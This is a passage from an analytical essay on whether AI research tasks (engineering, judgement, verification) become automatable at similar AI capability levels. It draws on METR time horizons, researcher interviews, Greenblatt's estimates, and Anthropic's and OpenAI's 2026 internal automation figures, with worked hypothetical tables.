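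For five leading AIs tested on METR's original suite, they matched at only 1.2 to 1.4 times the length. None of Zhao's main tests showed the risk of failure clearly falling during a task, and for these five AIs the results suggest that it rises.

The evidence for rising risk is fragile. In METR's newer suite, it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed. The evidence also depends on separate runs failing independently. If runs share a cause of failure, such as a fault in the testing setup, their results will agree more often, which makes the risk appear to rise.

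Zhao's estimate, if correct, has two possible explanations. Mistakes may build on each other as an AI works, or the difficulty of tasks for AI may grow faster than the time they take people. If mistakes build up, a laboratory could automate month-long projects sooner by splitting them into short pieces and checking each one, though this would help less if longer tasks are harder in themselves. Zhao suggests running AIs several times on shorter and longer versions of the same task, which METR's data don't include.

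## Whether engineering, judgement and verification share one difficulty scale

All of AI research can become automatable within a short period only if its tasks become automatable at similar levels of AI capability. METR's suites consist mostly of software work, and the study that found a nearly flat curve covered paid work of every kind. Neither is a sample of what AI researchers do, so a forecaster first needs a list of their tasks.

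### What AI researchers spend their time on

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. They described six kinds of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating with colleagues and studying other people's research. Owen divided the first four into eight smaller activities and summarised how easily the interviewees thought AI could take over each one:

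| Activity | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Planning particular experiments | Unclear | Researchers disagree on how formulaic it is |
| Writing a first working version | Easier | Coding assistants keep improving |
| Making a system faster or larger | Unclear | Mixed opinions on AI's reasoning and reliability |
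| Debugging | Easier | People can check fixes more easily |
| Organising large training runs | Unclear | Training data lacks many of the details |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive |
| Interpreting results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning about new situations |

All eight expected automation over the following five years to mainly affect implementation, such as coding and debugging, and disagreed mostly about its pace. Two thought that by 2029 AI would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Two others expected only a modest effect on research, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% very optimistic.

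Their accounts also suggest that the hardest activities take the least time. Six of them stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but these seem to take little time compared with engineering. One said that an AI that could run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their work. Another thought it would save only hours or days in a project lasting months.

The interviewees agreed about the order, as we would expect if a single ability governed all the tasks. But the reasons in the table are quite different, which suggests several sources of difficulty. The order also doesn't show how far apart the thresholds are.

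Engineering and judgement also overlap. A researcher who hits a bug while testing an idea has to guess at the cause and design a small experiment to check the guess, so debugging contains a small version of the research cycle. Debugging has no single difficulty threshold. Several interviewees thought that bugs with an explicit error message would be much easier for AI than code that runs but gives the wrong answer.

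### What a better task list would need

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of AI research and development tasks than O\*NET, the US catalogue of occupations. One O\*NET task, analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy and keeping AI services available to users.

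Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request and a person supervises. At 5, the task needs little or no human involvement.

They split a task whenever its parts might plausibly become automatable at very different times, and split tasks that involve research taste especially finely because people disagree about them. Splitting tasks can make the measured window open earlier, but it can't change when the window closes, because a combined task has to wait for its hardest part anyway. Suppose "monitoring training runs" consists of noticing crashes, which AI can do now, and deciding whether a disappointing run is worth continuing, which it will be able to do in five years. Counted as one task, monitoring becomes automatable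 in five years, but if it is split, noticing crashes counts as automatable now.

The ratings describe the present, so one task rated 2 could be a year from full automation and another could be ten years away. To estimate the difficulty spread, researchers would have to repeat the ratings as AI improves, or measure each task's difficulty in a common unit. They would also need to know which tasks are necessary. Epoch AI's researchers point out that AIs might not need to write summary memos if they can communicate in other ways, and that future AI research might not resemble human research at all.

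### Ease of checking as a second dimension

Two research tasks can take a person equally long but differ in how easy the work is to judge. A programmer can test in seconds whether a faster version of a program gives the same output as the old one, but nobody can check a choice of research direction that quickly.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that developers can train AIs on any task a computer can mark, so AIs tend to do better on automatically marked tests than on real work. To avoid this, testers would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers have. The critique *The "Length" of "Horizons"* objects that METR's tasks are all precisely specified and automatically checkable. If so, the trend in time horizons describes only the easily checked end of this second dimension.

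Ryan Greenblatt, who defended the *AI 2027* milestones against Newman's objection, argues that tasks differ greatly even at this end. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, his 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), focuses on tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and can be done with published ideas. An AI can begin such a task by writing tests, then repeatedly run them and fix whatever fails. A later test will probably expose any bad decision, so mistakes rarely ruin the project.

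Cheap checking helps twice, because developers can use the tasks for training and the AI can also check its own work as it goes. Greenblatt therefore distinguishes three levels:

- tasks that the AI can check for itself
- tasks that a developer can mark but the AI can't easily check while working
- tasks that are hard for anyone to check

He thinks the first two levels are much further apart than the last two. Many of METR's tasks seem to belong at the middle level, since METR's marking program can score a finished attempt without helping the AI during it.

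Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 the best public AIs had a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years on large, easily checked software tasks. This was around 20 times METR's figure, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a gap of about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than METR's. By these estimates, horizons on the two kinds of task differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or 21 to 24 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

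His evidence includes a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and his own experiments with software that coordinates several AI agents. He gave the agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to matching a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative, and the code quality was low.

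Greenblatt also tried a hard AI research task that was as easy to check as the software projects: improving something that people had already optimised well. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, whereas it had made 12 to 80 times as much on the software projects. It struggled to find good ideas and decide which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt treats the need for new ideas as a separate dimension of difficulty, and this result supports him, though it comes from a single task. He didn't reveal what any of these tasks were, so outsiders can't verify the estimates.

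Greenblatt also expected that by the end of 2026 the horizon on easily checked software tasks would reach years or decades at 50% success, but only hours or days at 90%. If the first figure is two years of work (4,000 hours) and the second is three days (24 hours), the success curve would lose about 1 log-odds for every tenfold increase in length, half of METR's slope. Greenblatt thinks that most failures come from differences between tasks. If he is right, AI could do half of the two-year projects in this group but still be unable to do a tenth of the three-day ones. Easily checked tasks would therefore vary widely in difficulty among themselves.

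Little AI research falls into this group. Greenblatt includes writing an optimised version of an experiment from a precise specification, building well-defined internal tools, and some cheap experiments with prompts. He excludes optimising a full-scale training run, because testing it is expensive, and is unsure about collecting data and building practice environments for AI. He expects that if AI excelled only at easily checked tasks, research would speed up moderately before something else held it back. He still raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because the results suggested that AI was improving faster in general.

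### Splitting long tasks into short ones

A reader of Greenblatt's post replied that human time overstates how hard these projects are. The reader suggested measuring a project by the shortest shift that would still allow an unlimited supply of people to finish it, with each person working only one shift. To help rebuild an existing program, a newcomer could choose one failing test, run the original program to see the correct behavior, fix that one thing and leave. A large team working this way could finish a project that would take one person a year. By this measure, AI's horizon on these tasks might be only a few days or a week.

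This would remove most of the anomaly. Three to five working days is 24 to 40 hours, only one or two doublings longer than METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, or four to seven months of progress. If we measured projects by the longest piece of work that people can't split, easily checked projects would lie near other tasks on the same scale. However, some of METR's tasks can also be split, so measuring them this way might lower the 12-hour estimate too.

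Greenblatt accepted that the horizon might be a few days on this definition, but argued that a horizon of a given length would then mean more. An AI that could replace a team whose members each work for one week might speed up AI research a lot, even if the team used up to 100 times the usual labour. AIs quickly absorb a project's state from written notes, so they may be better than people at working in shifts. Neither of them knows how much of AI research could be divided this way.

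There is now some evidence from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and that anyone can inspect. AIs must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their code, and reproduce the original output exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing 2,000 of its 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The ends of that range are three doublings apart, or about a year of progress.

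The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56%, the highest at the time, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. The models may have seen some of the original code in training, although they also rebuilt several programs for which there was no sign of this.

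MirrorCode partly answers the argument about shifts. An AI can't see how the original is organised, so it has to devise a structure for the whole program, which a newcomer on a short shift would find hard. But the toolkit has more than 40 commands, and once a structure exists, different people could probably write many of them separately. The AI can also run the original program at any time to get the right answer, which is rarely possible in research. A METR employee commented under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* that MirrorCode's tasks had turned out to be less representative of METR's suite, and that AIs could do some of them before the benchmark was finished.

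### The case for one scale

Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, doubts that AI's coding will get far ahead of its other skills. This is partly because a check at the end of a months-long project gives an AI little to learn from, even if the check is easy. Unless someone can also check the work along the way, such a project may be as hard to train on as a short task with no clear right answer. If long coding projects also need the same planning and judgement as research, their thresholds should lie close to those of research.

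Greenblatt's results rebut part of this argument, since an AI that writes its own tests creates the intermediate checks that Lifland thought would be missing. But this works only if the specification is clear. On vaguer software projects, Greenblatt finds that the main bottleneck is often the AI's taste, its instinct for good choices in less straightforward cases. Coding therefore includes both clearly specified tasks and harder ones that depend on taste, and automating the harder ones may well be as far away as automating research judgement.

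Whether research taste is a separate skill matters more. Lifland considers it fairly general, though he grants in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that expertise in a field helps. If he is right, a laboratory could improve taste in fields where results arrive quickly and use it in AI research, where they often arrive slowly. Greenblatt thinks that taste currently carries over poorly and improves mainly through pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text), unless developers train heavily in the relevant field. He also thinks pretraining may be progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

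In the earlier case with separate engineering and judgement abilities, the window grew from 8 to 38 months when judgement improved half as fast as engineering, and it would be about 67 months if judgement improved a third as fast. Greenblatt expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, which could shrink the lag quickly. The training experiments described earlier don't settle this, since most tested short problems with known answers and none tested choosing between experiments.

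An AI may also need less taste than the best researchers have. When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety research projects, he could often make up for the AI's poor choices by having it do the work more thoroughly. This way, the AI completed straightforward work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He also believes much progress in AI comes from fairly routine research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up progress a lot.

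Running more experiments to make up for weaker judgement becomes expensive when each experiment is expensive. If one in five of an expert's ideas works and one in 20 of an AI's does, the AI needs an average of 20 experiments per success, 15 more than the expert. At $100 per experiment, the extra 15 cost $1,500, which is less than the expert's salary for the time saved. At $1 million each, they cost $15 million. For small-scale work, the threshold for "choosing experiments" could therefore be close to the threshold for coding, but for large training runs it could be far higher. Greenblatt thinks AI is at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as the best human researchers.

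### Constant pressure on research tasks

If a research task lags behind the others, it may be hard, or developers may have neglected it. Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that neglect is unlikely in AI research. He says every leading laboratory wants to automate its own work, and puts other abilities first only when they help it earn or raise money. Laboratories therefore work on research tasks constantly, and it would be surprising if they had missed easy gains. He expects automation to advance more steadily in AI research than in other intellectual work.

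Suppose one research task and one teaching task become feasible every six months, until there are ten of each. Laboratories automate each research task as soon as they can, so automating all ten takes four and a half years. They ignore the teaching tasks until the end of that period, then automate all ten within a year. Teaching changes more suddenly than research, although the two sets of tasks have the same spread of difficulty.

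Steady pressure therefore removes one reason for delay, but it doesn't bring the thresholds closer together. The dates on which research tasks are automated should then reflect their difficulty. If their difficulties are far apart, the window will be long, and laboratories can't shorten it by turning to tasks they had been saving for later. In teaching, by contrast, the window could be short simply because developers started late.

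But pressure only improves skills that developers know how to train, so skills under equal pressure could still improve at different rates. Besides coding, Paleka lists learning what a particular researcher wants, monitoring experiments and spotting anomalies in data as promising tasks, partly because laboratories can record their own staff doing them at a keyboard. He knows of no such method for taste, where feedback is slow and sparse.

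### One project scored on length and on checking

A hypothetical project tests a new way to make language models cheaper to run. Its five tasks would take a person 310 hours in total. As in the earlier cases, the leading AI has a one-hour horizon today, horizons double every four months, and a 50% success rate is enough.

The first score uses length alone. The second adjusts length for ease of checking, using rough factors from Greenblatt's estimates. A task the AI can check for itself counts as 20 times shorter, and a task that is hard for anyone to check counts as 2.5 times longer. The third score also assumes AI improves half as fast on tasks that are hard to check. Dates are in months from today.

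| Task | Human time | Who can check it | Length alone | Length and checking | Slower progress on hard-to-check tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which version to test | 10 hours | Hard for anyone | 13.3 | 18.6 | 37.2 |
| Interpret the results | 20 hours | Hard for anyone | 17.3 | 22.6 | 45.2 |
| Run and monitor experiments | 40 hours | Developer | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Prepare the data | 80 hours | Developer | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
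| Write fast code to a precise specification | 160 hours | The AI itself | 29.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| **Window** | | | **16.0** | **13.3** | **33.2** |

Judged by length alone, the code would be the last task to become automatable and choosing the version would be the first. Also counting ease of checking moves the code from last to first, which fits the order that Owen's interviewees expected. But the window gets slightly shorter, because in this project the longest task is the easiest to check and the shortest tasks are the hardest to check.

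If the argument about shifts is right and the code counts as only 2.5 times shorter, it becomes automatable after 24 months and the window shrinks to 6.7 months. If the code were hard to check, and AI could itself check the choice of version and the interpretation of results, the window would be 38.6 months. A second dimension of difficulty can therefore move thresholds closer together or further apart, depending on whether the long tasks are easy to check.

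The second score uses two properties of each task but needs only one ability, because each task still has one adjusted length and one rising horizon determines when AI can do it. METR's finding that messier tasks lagged by a roughly constant amount is consistent with this. In the third score, the hard-to-check tasks fall further behind with every doubling, so no single adjusted length would stay correct over time.

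The slower progress affects only 30 of the project's 310 hours. AI can do the other 280 hours after 25 months, but for another year people still have to choose the version and interpret the results, which limits the speedup to about 10 times. For the next eight months they only have to interpret the results, and the limit is about 15 times.

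## What has been measured of research automation so far

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. The figures come from real work rather than tests, so they could show whether engineering, judgement and checking are becoming automatable together. But most are totals, which can rise quickly whether the underlying tasks are close in difficulty or far apart.

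### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task and a person supervises.

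Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. A person still supervises the work Claude leads, which is classed as AL4, so the 26% isn't the share of research in which AI could replace people. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where no person is involved.

Anthropic's own models did the grading. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the models graded a fifth of AL3 work as AL4, Claude would really lead only 10% of the work, and the other 16 points would be misgraded AL3 work. But the same error rate would also have raised the February figure, to at least 6% if 30% of the work was at AL3 by then. So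 lenient grading could explain most of the rise only if little work had reached AL3 by February or if the grading became more lenient later.

Grading from written records could also favour work that leaves more of them. Agents that write code leave long logs, while two researchers who decide over lunch to drop a project may leave no record. If so, the index gives too little weight to the decisions that may be hardest to automate.

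### Two ways to get the same jump

The rise from 1% to 26% could mean that many research tasks have similar thresholds. If the thresholds for AL4 follow a bell curve and AI's ability grows at a steady rate, then its ability rose by 1.68 standard deviations in six months, from 2.33 below the mean threshold to 0.64 below it. At that rate, Claude would lead half of the work by late October 2026, 90% by March 2027 and 99% by July 2027.

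The climb from 1% to 99% would take less than 17 months. If horizons double every four months, that is about four doublings, enough to go from a 10-hour task to one of about 180 hours. On these assumptions the gap could be even smaller, because the February figure was under 1%. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, got similar dates by extrapolating Anthropic's data. He expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

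But the same jump could come from a grading cut-off. For example, suppose 100 equally large tasks were scored on a version of the scale that allows fractions, with 26 at 3.9 and 74 at 3.2 in February. If every task gained 0.15 over six months, the first group would reach 4.05, passing the cut-off of 4 for "leads", and the second would reach 3.35. The index would rise from 0 to 26%, although every task had made the same small improvement. At that rate, the index would then stay at 26% for another 26 months, until the other 74 tasks crossed the cut-off in October 2028.

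Both accounts fit the published totals but predict different future values. The bell curve would put the index at almost three quarters by the end of 2026. A breakdown by kind of work would also help distinguish the accounts. If the 26% were nearly all coding, with planning hardly changed, the jump would be weak evidence that research tasks are becoming automatable together.

The index could rise without AI taking over any work from people. If Anthropic counts work by volume, and Claude's agents add 35 units of new work to 99 units that people still lead, Claude would lead 26% of the total. This kind of extra work is plausible, since Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August.

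### Writing code and leading work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a much higher figure for code, with Claude writing over 80% of what Anthropic merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that this is a share of code, not of people.

The code share measures only who wrote the code, whereas the index measures who led the work across all of Anthropic's AI research and development. If an engineer specifies each function, checks it and sends it back for changes, Claude may write every line but still be working at AL3.

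Writing code therefore has a lower threshold than leading a research task. Claude's share of the code passed 26% at some point between February 2025 and May 2026, and the share of work it led reached 26% in August 2026, roughly 3 to 18 months later. Each share is a total across many tasks, so the delay between the easiest coding task and the hardest research decision could be much longer.

Reviewing code has also lagged behind writing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint as Claude produces more code, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. But this doesn't prove that AI can't review code, because a company may keep human reviewers if it doesn't yet trust AI to check AI. The delay would then depend partly on how much reliability the company requires.

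### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

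This definition describes the kind of task but doesn't set a success rate or limit how much help the AI can get. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for several ranges of task length. But over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If the agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for instance, they did fewer than 35% without help. Some interventions may have been convenient rather than necessary, so the agents might have finished a few more tasks alone.

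Ramez Naam, who argues that test scores exaggerate progress on real work, reads OpenAI's results more pessimistically. He concludes that the 80% horizon on real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. In METR's tests, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of 60 to 90 minutes, between those of OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Success on longer tasks can rise while the 80% horizon stays the same. Suppose agents continue to succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, but their success on eight-hour tasks rises from 40% to 60%. This flattens the success curve. If the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, the 50% horizon grows from under 4 hours to about 34. A laboratory that checks all of the agents' work would see rapid progress, but a laboratory that needs 80% reliability would see no improvement.

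Researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI, and OpenAI found that they delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time. A 15-minute task in July may therefore be harder than one in January, so AI could have improved somewhat even if the measured horizon stayed flat. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those probably include many that are hard to check, so even Naam's figure may apply to the easier part of research.

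OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's six categories of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have since grown noticeably. High-level planning was still a very small share of the text.

However, the volume of text is a poor measure of ability. A decision to abandon a project may take 100 words, while the code to continue it takes 10,000 lines. Planning could remain a tiny share of the text even if AI made every decision. A better measure would be how often researchers follow an AI's plan without changing it.

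There is stronger evidence that AI has taken over some debugging. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined on one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another human support channel. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected this, since they considered debugging one of the easier activities to automate.

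By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this as a measure of how much work people hand over, not how many researchers agents can replace. If three agents try the same fix and two fail, the running time of all three still counts towards the total.

### Judgement compared with engineering

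Some research tasks have quickly gone from difficult to nearly solved. In CORE-Bench, an AI gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. But the AI knows exactly what it has to reproduce, so these scores are weak evidence of how well AI does work whose results are hard to judge.

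Anthropic has also compared its models' choice of the next step in a research session with a person's choice. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. That is a gain of about 1.3 log-odds a year, while an AI with METR's typical slope and a four-month doubling time gains about 1.8. By this rough comparison, judgement was improving at about 70% of the speed of engineering. However, the two scales measure different things, and choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a research programme. According to the same summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

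Independent case studies found a wider gap between engineering and research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions so that they couldn't repeat answers from their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results. If one ability governs both, acceptable research must require more of it than the engineering does, though two case studies can't show how much more. The original authors knew the questions best, but they may have been strict about answers that differed from their own.

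### A faster overall pace

The evidence for faster progress overall is stronger than the evidence about particular tasks. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

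Amdahl's law can be used to compare this pace with the automation index. The AI Futures forecasters calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did some tasks instantly and didn't help with the rest, it would have to do 41% of the work to produce that speedup. Doing only the 26% that Claude leads would make progress 1.35 times as fast. The speedup reaches 1.7 if AI also makes the 64% of work at AL3 about 1.3 times as fast. These calculations assume that progress depends only on how fast people and agents work, but it also depends on computing power for experiments.

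METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Research can therefore speed up a lot before the last tasks can be automated. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking this possibility in an earlier risk report.

Employees report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. To make the whole company 12 times faster, AI would have to do about 92% of the work instantly. METR considers these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding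 up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says that this model probably hasn't met the threshold.

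The pace of research could double without all research tasks becoming automatable together. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, AI could do the easier half of the work instantly while people still do all of the harder half. AI could also double the pace by making every task twice as fast, perhaps without fully automating any of them.

Faster progress can lengthen the automation window if it affects only some tasks. The table uses the earlier case, in which engineering and judgement tasks take a person between 40 and 167 hours and the leading AI starts with a one-hour horizon. Horizons double every four months, or every two months for tasks where progress speeds up. Dates are in months from the start.

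| Where progress doubles | First task | Last task | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.3 | 29.5 | 8.2 |
| Engineering and judgement | 10.6 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| Engineering only | 10.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 |

METR's estimate of doubled progress applies to well-specified tasks, so it could fit either of the last two rows. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That conclusion covers AI's current ability on the hardest tasks, not how fast it is improving at them. Outsiders would need repeated measurements of AI's judgement over time to choose between the two rows, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that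 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.
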